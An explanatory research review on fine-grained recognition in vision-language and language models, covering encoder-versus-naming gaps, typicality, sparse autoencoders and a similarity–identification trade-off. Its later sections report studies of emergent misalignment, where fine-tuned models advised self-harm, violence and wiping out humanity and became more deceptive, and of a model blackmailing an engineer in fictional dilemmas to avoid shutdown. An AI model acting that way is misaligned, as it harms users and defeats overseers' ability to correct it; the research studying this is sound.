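A vision-language model can fail to name a narrow category for several reasons. The encoder may give two warblers nearly identical vectors, or the connector may blur a difference that the encoder captured. The language model may receive the difference without having learned which name goes with it, or may never have learned the name. It may also just answer "bird", the tendency that Sawyer and colleagues measured.

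CLIP has an advantage at naming narrow categories because it learned to match images with names using a text network trained alongside its image network. VLM developers keep the image network and discard the text network, so the language model has to learn the matches again, usually from far less data. *African or European Swallow?* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2024) gives the example of InstructBLIP, a VLM that was pretrained on about 100 million samples, while its image network had trained on 11 billion.

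### How large is the gap?

*Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) compared ten VLMs with two encoders that VLMs commonly use. GPT-4, given the full list of 1,000 ImageNet categories, named 60.6% of the photographs correctly, while the better encoder scored 79.2%. LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM that much of this research uses, named only 10.2% of flowers correctly when given the list of 102 names, while its own encoder scored 76.0%.

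Scores are harder to interpret when a model has no list of names to choose from. Geigle and colleagues point out that "dog", "spitz" and "Dutch barge dog" are all correct answers for a Keeshond, but a test may accept only one of them. They therefore turned nine datasets into multiple-choice tests with four options, using a version of CLIP to find the three wrong names that best fitted each photograph. The best of 12 VLMs scored 64.1%, while random guessing would score 25%.

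Three of these VLMs used encoders that stayed frozen throughout training, so Geigle and colleagues could compare each VLM directly with its encoder. The VLMs were consistently worse, by less than 10 points on man-made objects but by 40 to 50 points on cat and dog breeds. On ImageNet photographs that the encoder got wrong, the VLMs did little better than guessing. The encoder's accuracy therefore seems to limit the VLM's, though some of those photographs may be hard for any system.

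Ghosh and colleagues extended this method to 15 newer VLMs with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Their wrong options were so hard to rule out that cutting the list of flower names from 102 to five raised CLIP's score only from 75.2% to 78.3%. They used a close relative of CLIP to choose those options, so the test was probably harder for CLIP than for the VLMs, and the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

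The gap varied widely between models. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL scored 87.9%, only 4.6 points behind its encoder. CogVLM scored 77.3% on narrow categories and a version of LLaVA-NeXT scored 58.1%, but both scored about 48% on general questions about images, so a developer who looked only at general benchmarks would miss the difference.

The newest large test is *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026). It asked 18 open VLMs, with up to 38 billion parameters, to classify 100,000 photographs of living things at every level from phylum to species, without giving them options to choose from. The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers.

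| Phylum | Class | Family | Genus | Scientific name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72.5 | 54.5 | 38.2 | 24.7 | 12.3 |

Half the photographs show chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates, so the phylum score is less impressive than it looks. The best VLM gave the right scientific name 26.9% of the time, compared with 54.4% for the specialist model BioCLIP 2. The comparison favours BioCLIP 2, because it chooses from a fixed list of names and was trained on the collection the photographs came from.

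When Rayeed and colleagues asked VLMs for common names, the models were right only 3.9% of the time, but when given four options, they were right 64.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but cannot retrieve it. The higher score is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the wrong options were random members of the same class. If the right answer is a warbler and the other options are a duck, an owl and a heron, a rough idea of the bird's shape is enough to choose correctly. The VLMs also gave the right scientific name three times as often as the right common name, so some of the "wrong" common names may have been acceptable alternatives.

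### Cannot see it, or cannot name it?

Linear probes give better evidence about where the distinction is lost. If a probe can separate two breeds that the VLM can't name, the problem is in naming them. The distinction may be lost in the encoder if even a probe there can't separate them.

Zhang and colleagues probed LLaVA-1.5 at its encoder and at the last layer of its language model. The table shows the percentage of photographs classified correctly.

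| Method | ImageNet | Flowers | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder | 85.2 | 98.6 | 91.5 |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 77.1 | 96.2 | 82.8 |
| VLM's answer to an open question | 22.8 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| Highest-scoring name on the list | 47.6 | 26.8 | 48.8 |

Most of the information about flowers was still present in the last layer, yet the VLM almost never named them correctly. It scored zero on cars partly because the correct label is usually a make, model and year, which few people would give unprompted.

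For the last row, the researchers bypassed the VLM's written answer. They calculated how probable it found each name on the list, with and without the photograph, and ranked the names by

t × p(name, given photograph and question) + (1 − t) × p(name, given question alone)

When t is greater than 1, this penalises names to which the language model gives a high probability regardless of the picture. The method doubled the ImageNet score, so part of the problem was in extracting the answer from the model. But the score was still almost 30 points below the probe's.

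A probe has an unfair advantage because it trains on labelled photographs of every category. But CLIP scored 74.8% on ImageNet, 76.0% on flowers and 77.5% on cars without such training, by using its own text network to match photographs to names. LLaVA-1.5's main problem on these datasets was therefore naming.

### Four sources of error

In June 2026, Yu and colleagues published a broader analysis that separates four possible causes: the encoder may not distinguish the categories, the VLM may not connect visual differences to names, the connector may degrade the visual information, and the training may cover categories unevenly.

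The image encoder sometimes limits how well a VLM can name narrow categories. On photographs of aircraft variants, linear classifiers using VLMs' visual features reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 95.4% for the best specialist network. The gap was much smaller on birds, at 91.7% against 93.1%. How the encoder is trained seems to matter more than its size. DINOv2 was trained partly with a contrastive loss, which pulls the representations of matching images together and pushes others apart. On birds, a small DINOv2 scored 8.1 points higher than a larger encoder trained to reconstruct hidden parts of its input. Moving to the next size of DINOv2 added only 0.6 points on average.

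Naming is the bigger problem in specialised fields. Yu and colleagues tested LLaVA on overhead images of aircraft. A probe identified the aircraft type 94.8% of the time, but LLaVA answered only 60.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly. For skin conditions, the figures were 81.3% and 41.8%. Newer models had the same problem with the overhead images. Fine-tuning on images from these fields substantially improved the answers, which suggests that the main problem was a lack of training on the names.

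The pattern was reversed for ordinary photographs of aircraft. Qwen2.5-VL answered 94.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while a probe on its features scored 62.1%. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the visual features are the weak point. However, the probe had to choose among 100 aircraft and the VLM only among the options in the question, so the two scores can't be compared directly.

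Some VLMs can also generate pictures, so researchers can test the reverse of naming by having a model draw a category from its name. A classifier using the features of one such model, UniWorld-V1, identified 86.0% of real bird photographs, but only 64.9% of the pictures the model generated from species names. For aircraft, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 27.0%. Poor drawing could explain some of the drop, but the pictures often lacked the visible traits that define the species.

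The connector also loses some of the information needed to identify narrow categories. In LLaVA, passing the encoder's vectors through the connector lowered a probe's accuracy from 79.8% to 73.2% on birds and from 81.2% to 78.1% on dogs. Yu and colleagues attribute this to captions that are broader than the objects in the pictures and to the mismatch between visual and language representations. When they retrained the connector on text that named the exact category, accuracy recovered to 80.7% on dogs but only to 75.1% on birds. These losses are much smaller than the gap between a probe's accuracy at identifying categories and LLaVA-1.5's accuracy at naming them.

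Accuracy also varies widely between categories. On yes-or-no questions about bird species, LLaVA was right almost 90% of the time for some species and about 30% for others, well below the 50% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of examples per species, it did well on all of them, so the difficult species were not inherently harder to learn. Almost none of these species appeared in LLaVA's original image training, and Yu and colleagues suggest that the differences came from what the language model had already learned from text.

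A weak link between picture and name also makes a VLM easy to mislead. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting the wrong species, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about birds fell from 71.5% to 28.7%. On multiple-choice questions it fell only from 74.0% to 63.0%, perhaps because the model could still compare the options with one another.

### Which changes help?

Ghosh and colleagues rebuilt LLaVA, adding one change at a time. The table shows its accuracy on narrow categories and on general questions about images, along with the gain from each change in percentage points.

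| Version | Narrow categories | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining on captions | 52.8 | 39.3 |
| Connector pretrained on captions | 57.9 (+5.1) | 41.2 (+1.9) |
| Newer language model | 63.0 (+5.1) | 48.3 (+7.1) |
| Better encoder | 68.0 (+5.0) | 49.5 (+1.2) |
| Language model also trained during pretraining | 73.4 (+5.4) | 49.9 (+0.4) |
| Qwen2-VL, for comparison | 87.9 | 62.4 |

The size of each gain depends on what else is in the model. On average across several combinations, using the newer language model added 7.5 points on narrow categories, unfreezing the language model added 5.5, and using the better encoder added 4.5 if the connector had been pretrained. The newer language model helped about as much with general questions, but the other two changes mainly helped with narrow categories.

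A better encoder doesn't necessarily produce a better VLM. When Geigle and colleagues replaced CLIP with SigLIP, which is 27 points more accurate at naming aircraft, the VLM's accuracy on aircraft rose by only 3 points. On food, SigLIP was 2 points more accurate than CLIP, but the VLM gained 12. Higher resolution added only about one point on average, perhaps because photographs in these datasets usually show one large object in the centre.

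Even with these changes, the rebuilt LLaVA scored 14.5 points below Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's instruction tuning accounted for only 2.4 of those points. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the rest to the amount of pretraining, since Qwen2-VL trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words, plus their visual equivalents) and their own models on less than half a billion. This explanation is plausible, but they lacked the resources to test it, and the two models' designs also differ.

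Larger models are also better at narrow names, although their scores remain low. In Rayeed and colleagues' test, increasing InternVL3 from 8 to 38 billion parameters raised its accuracy from 49.7% to 68.3% on biological classes and from 12.4% to 18.9% on scientific names. The researchers conclude that scale helps mostly with broad categories. This is true in percentage points, but the relative gain was larger for scientific names, at about half, than for classes, at just over a third. In the Qwen3-VL family, the larger model was better at scientific names and worse at classes.

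### Frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from open models that are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. But Yu and colleagues included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and both became less accurate as the categories narrowed. They also tested whether models could identify the features that distinguish birds. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right about colours 61% of the time, up from 47% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its accuracy on shapes stayed just under 50%.

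WorldVQA, a test that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in early 2026, requires exact names, so "dog" is wrong for a Bichon Frise. According to The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.4%, Claude Opus 4.5 36.8% and GPT-5.2 28%. The models did better on brands and sports than on nature, where they often gave generic answers such as "flower". The test also covers landmarks, artworks and famous people, so the totals don't only measure how well the models separate similar categories.

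All of these models now have successors. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results on fine-grained recognition for GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. The closest is OpenAI's score of 71.7% for GPT-6.2 on "image understanding", up from 47.4% for GPT-6, reported in TechRadar's *ChatGPT claims it's much better at understanding photos now*. The article does not say whether the test involved narrow categories. Given an improvement that large, the newest models may not have the same weaknesses as the open ones.

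### Teaching the names

More training of the same kind can close the gap, which suggests that the learning method is not at fault. Zhang and colleagues froze LLaVA-1.5's encoder and language model and trained only the connector on photographs paired with their category names, using the usual next-word loss. Accuracy on open questions rose from 22.8% to 85.7% on ImageNet, from 5.9% to 97.6% on flowers and from zero to 90.4% on cars. These scores are within about a point of those of a classifier trained directly on the encoder's features.

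LLaVA-1.5 could also learn the names from captions. The researchers had GPT-4 write a short caption for each photograph and told it to include the correct name. After training on these captions instead of classification labels, the model still reached 92.0% on flowers and 85.4% on cars.

The original training data also helps explain which categories LLaVA-1.5 failed to name. The model correctly identified 82.7% of photographs from ImageNet categories that appeared more than 10,000 times in that data, but only 3.0% from categories that appeared fewer than ten times. CLIP's accuracy showed no such relationship with these counts, so the rare categories were not simply harder to recognise visually. Training LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet removed the relationship.

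Specialised training can damage a model's other abilities, but developers can largely avoid this by mixing in general data. Yu and colleagues trained a version of InternVL on narrow categories after its general training, and its score on document questions fell from 42.4% to 20.4%. When they mixed the two kinds of data equally, it scored 41.1% on document questions and named birds just as well. Zhang and colleagues found that a similar mixture also raised LLaVA-1.5's score by 11.8 points on factual questions about objects in photographs, such as where an animal comes from.

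The gap between VLMs and their encoders therefore comes mainly from how developers train and join the parts. Neither gradient descent nor next-word prediction prevents a VLM from naming narrow categories. The encoder can still limit performance, as it does for some aircraft, and better encoders reduce that problem.

However, learning some names may not help a VLM much with others. Geigle and colleagues added photographs from 500 ImageNet categories to a VLM's pretraining, with captions that named each object. Accuracy rose by 5.1 points on those categories but fell by 1.7 on the other 500. Adding the photographs as questions and answers during instruction tuning raised accuracy by 6.2 points on the trained categories and 2.4 on the others. Most of the benefit still went to the trained categories, so the many categories that rarely appear in any training data remain a problem.

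## Do language models separate close meanings?

A vision-language model's trouble with Keeshonds can come from its image encoder or from its language model. Testing language models on text alone rules out the image encoder as the cause. Text is also easier to use as training data than photographs, because writers already use different words for robins and penguins, so nobody has to add narrow labels.

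Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, conclude that language models group words into broad categories much as people do, but miss finer distinctions within those categories.

### Is a penguin a good example of a bird?

Shani and colleagues took 1,049 items in 34 categories from three psychology studies of the 1970s, two of them by Eleanor Rosch. People in those studies had rated each item's typicality, or how good an example it is of its category. An orange, for instance, is a very typical fruit, while a squash is a poor example. The researchers compared these ratings with the embeddings, or word vectors, of more than 40 language models with up to 72 billion parameters.

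A model's static embedding of "robin" is the vector it looks up before any further processing. The model's later layers turn this into contextual embeddings, which depend on the surrounding words. To get these, the researchers put each item into a sentence of the form "This is a robin."

To test broad categories, the researchers used the k-means algorithm to sort the embeddings into as many groups as people had used, then scored how well these groups matched the human categories, with 0 meaning chance and 1 a perfect match. Every model scored above chance. The best layer of each model scored about 0.55 on average, and BERT-large, an early model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers picked each model's best layer after seeing the scores. For static embeddings, the paper's text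 gives an average of about 0.45, but every model listed in its detailed results scored below 0.3.

The typicality test measured how closely the embedding of an item, such as "robin", points in the same direction as the embedding of its category, "bird". It then checked whether ranking the items by this similarity gave the same order as the human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows results for the largest of the three studies, which had 552 items.

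| Model | Static embeddings | Layer that grouped the words best |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.35 | has no layers |
| CLIP's text network | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed vector, scores better than Llama 3 in this table. It probably doesn't represent birds better than Llama 3 does, so the test may be missing much of what large models can do.

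Judging typicality is also different from telling items apart. A model with clearly separate vectors for robins, sparrows and penguins would still score badly on typicality if it placed "penguin" as close to "bird" as "robin" is. This could happen because people writing about penguins often mention that they are birds.

The paper's main typicality results come from static embeddings, which leave out nearly all of a large model's computation. Contextual embeddings mostly did no better, which partly reduces this concern, but they were taken from the layer that best separated categories, which may not be the best layer for typicality. The researchers did not train linear probes or ask the models which birds are typical. They also could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because the method needs access to the embeddings.

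### Compression and distortion

Shani and colleagues explain their results by saying that language models compress meanings more aggressively than people do. Their measure scores any way of sorting n items into groups:

L = complexity + β × distortion

complexity = log₂ n − (1/n) × sum over groups of (group size × log₂ group size)

distortion = average squared distance from an item's embedding to the centre of its group

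Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group gives about the item's identity. Complexity is zero when everything is in one group, but distortion is high, and giving every item its own group removes the distortion but raises complexity to its maximum. A low L means a good compromise between the two, and β is the weight on distortion, which the researchers set to 1.

The k-means groups in the models' embeddings had a lower L than the human categories, whatever the number of groups. Shani and colleagues take this to mean that models are biased towards statistical efficiency, while people keep less efficient concepts because these help with flexible reasoning.

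However, the comparison is biased against the human categories. Suppose a model's embeddings place four animals along a line, with robin at 0, penguin at 3, trout at 4 and salmon at 5. People would group the two birds together and the two fish together. This grouping has a complexity of 1 bit and a distortion of 1.25, so L is 2.25. K-means would leave the robin by itself and group the penguin with the fish. That grouping has a complexity of 0.81 bits and a distortion of 0.5, so L is 1.31 and it counts as more efficient.

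K-means reduces squared distances to group centres, which are what the distortion term measures. People have no embeddings, so the distortion of their categories is also calculated from the model's embeddings. The human categories were therefore very likely to score worse, whatever the models had learned about meaning. L also doesn't seem to predict a model's ability. Across 13 models, Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between L and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge (r = −0.20, p = 0.51).

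They also examined 57 copies of OLMo-7B saved between steps 1,000 and 557,000 of its training. Agreement with the human categories rose from almost zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps, then improved slowly. Meanwhile, the layer with the best agreement moved from 29 to 23. This fits the pattern of learning broad categories before finer distinctions, but the agreement score covers only broad categories, so it cannot show when the model learned to separate the items within them.

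### Narrow concepts inside a model

Researchers can look for narrow concepts more directly with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a model's activations, x, as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(Ax + b)

x̂ = Df + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × sum of f

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f measures how active one feature is, and each column of D is that feature's direction in the model's activations. The first part of the loss decreases as reconstruction becomes more accurate, and the second penalises feature activity so that most features are inactive most of the time.

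Anthropic researchers trained three such dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and published the results in their Transformer Circuits Thread. The smallest dictionary, with about 1 million features, had one for San Francisco. The next, with 4 million, had two related features in its place, and the largest, with 34 million, had eleven narrower ones. Nearby features stood for particular places such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "feature splitting" for this replacement of one feature with several narrower ones.

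A model can have a concept even when researchers find no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Rare concepts needed larger dictionaries, and the researchers estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active features to have its own feature. A model can also represent a specific concept by combining broader features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" together identify New York City.

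Splitting may partly come from the method, though. Suppose the model represents a question mark by adding two perpendicular directions of length one, for "punctuation" and "question mark". A dictionary that uses both features has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while one that uses a single feature pointing halfway between them has a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. A larger dictionary has room for such a combined feature for every punctuation mark, so it can lower the penalty by dropping the broad "punctuation" feature. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives splitting from the conditions an optimal dictionary must meet.

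*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives punctuation as an example of a broad concept that can disappear from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary even though the model may still use it. It also cites a finding that when the dictionary is twice as large, only a third of its features represent new concepts. The rest represent much the same concepts as the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

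*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this on small networks trained on artificial tasks, where the number of meaningful features has a known limit. As the dictionary grew, the number of features levelled off if the penalty was strong enough but kept growing if it was weak, which suggests that the extra features were spurious. Eleven San Francisco features are therefore weak evidence that the model itself has eleven separate concepts of the city.

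Dictionaries can also miss distinctions that a model makes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test on a model trained on records of chess games. Chess needs narrow distinctions, since moving a bishop one square changes the position. Linear probes recovered the state of the board from the model's activations with a score of 0.98, while the best dictionaries scored 0.85. For a similar model with random weights, the dictionary score was 0.01, so the information came from training.

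### When one small difference decides the answer

A small error can also break a program. One of Claude 3 Sonnet's features responds to a variable misspelt "rihgt" in Python, and to similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not to typing errors in English prose. The feature is also broad, responding to division by zero and invalid inputs as well as misspelt variables. When the Anthropic researchers turned the feature up on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they turned it down on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

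Another feature responds to the name of a function if the function adds numbers but not if it multiplies them, even when the name is the same and the rest of the code is almost identical. The feature also responds when the function only calls another function that does the adding. Forcing the feature on in code without any addition made the model treat the code as addition, so the model evidently uses this distinction.

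Computer-checked proofs are an even stricter test, because the checker rejects a proof if any step fails. A model that regularly confused "less than" with "at most" would have many of its proofs rejected. Language models now write long programs and long computer-checked proofs, so they must be able to separate many close meanings in these fields. But they can often run the program or the checker and try again, so their success does not show how often they get such distinctions right the first time.

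### Narrow training with broad effects

Even when a model can separate two meanings, teaching it something about one may still affect how it treats the other. The clearest example is emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on one narrow kind of bad answer makes the model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) reports that experts surveyed before publication found this highly unexpected.

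Both "write insecure code" and "harm the user" would explain all the training examples. Something similar happened in the four-item network of Saxe and colleagues, where the network applied a new fact about canaries to every living thing if it had not yet learned to tell them apart. But GPT-4o could already tell programming from medical advice, so an inability to separate the subjects cannot be the whole explanation.

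One proposal is that models learn broad misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one task. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this view to Soligo and colleagues. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a result that fits this view. They varied the learning schedule during one narrow fine-tuning task to look for a different solution, but none of their strong runs fitted the training data as well while leaving the model better behaved elsewhere. A different kind of search might still find such a solution.

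Developers can also push a model towards the narrow lesson. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* examines methods such as penalising the model for moving away from a safe version of itself, or mixing other examples into the training data. Domingues and colleagues report that such measures reduce the spread of misalignment without eliminating it.

The spread is not uniform, as Li and colleagues found when they fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt in the model's activations:

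distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Another model scored the fine-tuned models' answers for harmfulness. Prompts closer to the training data produced more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The models showed almost no such relationship before fine-tuning. The correlation somewhat overstates the strength of the relationship, because it is based on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and on each model's best layer. For the three advice datasets, the closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

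Li and colleagues then changed the format of the training data but kept its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in the length of the answers, another superficial feature of the data, explained most of why a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once.

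Fine-tuning on bad medical advice and fine-tuning on insecure code do not seem to produce the same change inside a model. Li and colleagues tested a version of the popular explanation that fine-tuning strengthens a general "evil" character in the model, by looking for a common direction of misalignment in the activations. Removing the direction found in a model trained on bad medical advice lowered that model's rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

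### Which behaviours change?

Most studies measure emergent misalignment with a few general questions and report a single rate. EMERGE, a more detailed benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, measures eight behaviours with 3,202 test items. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and left out test items from the same subject area as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models barely changed.

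For each behaviour, they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model misbehaves every time. For example, if a model's rate of deception rises from 60% to 77%, the shift is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. The table shows average shifts for five of the models.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Flattering agreement with users | Help with weapons of mass destruction |
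|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.036 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The shifts were not clearly related to model size. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least, but this may not be a general trend. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual design. Ministral-3-14B lost almost seven percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so the effect of chance is unclear.

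Two models with the same score on the usual eight questions could behave differently. In 68% of such pairs, the models' shifts differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on one insecure-code dataset scored zero on the usual questions but had an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination. A single score can therefore miss the effects of training that generalise only to certain behaviours.

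Researchers still disagree about why it spreads at all. Domingues and colleagues list three kinds of explanation: an existing "persona" that fine-tuning strengthens, the intentions that the training data imply, and properties of the training process. The evidence for each comes from different models and data, so the explanations are hard to test against one another.

### Alignment training that stays too narrow

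Good behaviour often generalises less than developers want. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

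Even then, the improvement was mostly confined to similar dilemmas. Training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. The model has to extend the broad category of good behaviour to kinds of situation that were absent from training, much as a classifier trained on bloodhounds and Pekinese has to recognise a papillon as a dog.

Kutasov and colleagues trace the original misbehaviour mainly to a similar gap. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chats, but in the dilemmas the model acted by itself with software tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the tasks did not need the tools.

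But training data does not have to look like the test. In another experiment, the model trained on chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these chats worked as well on the fictional dilemmas as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies. That model also did best in the broader audit. The researchers think the chats taught it principles as well as actions. The quality of the answers also mattered. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

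Other attempts to teach general principles have had mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's intended character, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training one of its models on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs made little difference in realistic chat and agent tests. The training's effects in situations similar to those in the documents tended to disappear after later reasoning training.

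Language models can therefore generalise too broadly, spreading a fault learned from code far beyond that code, or too narrowly, behaving well only in situations like those in training. The fine-tuning examples alone do not determine which happens. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could still adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had trained on beforehand.

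## Is there a fixed limit, or does the gap close with data and scale?

The claim that networks are bad at narrow distinctions could mean that no network can draw them, that networks need far more examples than people do, or that current datasets contain too few examples. More data would fix a shortage of examples, but it wouldn't help if networks couldn't draw such distinctions at all. Networks already name hundreds of bird species correctly, so they can draw at least some narrow distinctions. But they may still face a limit if they can get better at telling similar things apart only by getting worse at judging how similar those things are.

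### The formal case for a limit

*Bound by Semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest formal case for a fixed limit. It compares two tasks in which a system sees two items and then a probe. In the similarity task, the system must choose the item more like the probe, for example by judging whether a crow or a duck is more like a jay. In the identification task, the probe is one of the two items, and the system must choose which one.

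The theory assumes that the system gives each item a similarity score, g, and chooses at random in proportion to the scores:

probability of choosing item i = g(item i, probe) / sum over all items of g(item, probe)

An item with three times the score of its rival therefore wins three times out of four.

The system also has a finite semantic resolution, a distance beyond which it cannot grade how similar two inputs are. In the simplest version of the theory, inputs within that distance of the probe score 1 and all others score 0. Let b be the fraction of all inputs that score 1.

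In the similarity task, the system is certain to be right if exactly one item is in range, which happens with probability 2b(1 − b). Otherwise the scores tie and it has to guess. In the identification task, the right item always scores 1, so the system guesses only if the other item is in range too, which has probability b. If b is the same for every probe, the chances of success are

p_S = 2b(1 − b) + ½[b² + (1 − b)²] = 1/2 + b − b²

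p_I = 1 − b/2

Ties become more common as the number of items, n, grows. The chance of identifying the right item is then

p_I = [1 − (1 − b)ⁿ] / (nb)

which is close to 1/(nb) when n is large. The table gives the results for two values of b.

| b | Similarity, two items | Identification, two items | Similarity, ten items | Identification, ten items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
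| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With two items, widening the range from 0.1 to 0.5 improves similarity judgements by 16 points but lowers identification by 20 points. Beyond 0.5, both get worse. With ten items, a range of 0.5 leaves identification at only 0.20, and Nurisso and colleagues suggest that this is why large models struggle with pictures that contain many objects. A narrower range does much better on both tasks with ten items. The trade-off remains, but the best range for similarity judgements drops from 0.5 to about 0.14.

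If some regions of the input space are more crowded than others, b varies from probe to probe, and its variance is subtracted from p_S. Similarity judgements should therefore be harder for natural photographs than for evenly spread inputs, such as the angles of a rotating object.

### Tests on real networks

Nurisso and colleagues first tested the theory on a tiny network that squeezes 50 inputs into 10 numbers and then tries to restore them:

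output = ReLU(WᵀWx)

When the network was trained only to reproduce its input, it got better at identification but not at similarity. When it was trained to judge which points on a circle were closest together, it improved at both until it reached the boundary the theory predicts. After that, it kept improving at identification but got worse at similarity. Nobody had built in a cut-off, but the network gave distant points negative scores and ReLU turned all of these into zero, so the network could no longer tell distant points from very distant ones.

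Within the cut-off, the network's similarity scores fell roughly in a straight line with distance instead of staying at 1. The formulas for that case, which fitted the results well, are

p_S = 1/2 + b − 0.807b²

p_I = 1 − 0.307b

At b = 0.5 these give 0.80 and 0.85, compared with 0.75 for both in the simplest version, so even crude grading of similarity makes the trade-off less severe.

The second test used the image classifier ResNet-50 and the CUB bird photographs. For the similarity task, the network had to choose which of two species was the closer evolutionary relative of a third. The loss was a weighted sum:

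loss = (1 − α) × identification loss + α × similarity loss

Over a middle range of cut-offs, a high α improved similarity judgements by up to 25% and typically lowered identification by 10% to 20%. It also helped the network generalise to species held out of training. Near one cut-off value, a moderate α improved both scores compared with training for identification alone. The researchers applied the cut-off themselves when they scored the network, so this test can't show that the network has one of its own.

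The evidence from larger models is weaker. The researchers told three small open language models when two people were born and asked which was born closer to a third year. Accuracy fell as the third year moved away from the other two, as if the models could grade similarity only over 70 or 80 years. But when the researchers listed n people, up to 100, and asked who was born in a particular year, accuracy fell slowly as the list grew, not in proportion to 1/n. Language models can apparently find an exact match in a long list with little interference.

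Two vision-language models behaved more as the theory predicts. When asked which of four shapes was nearest to a red cross, they made more mistakes if the cross was far from all four. When they had to find a matching colour among 4 to 12 coloured squares, their accuracy fell as the number of squares increased, and the theory fits the curve. Nurisso and colleagues accept that this is evidence of finite resolution and that they have not yet demonstrated the trade-off itself in large models.

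### Ways around the trade-off

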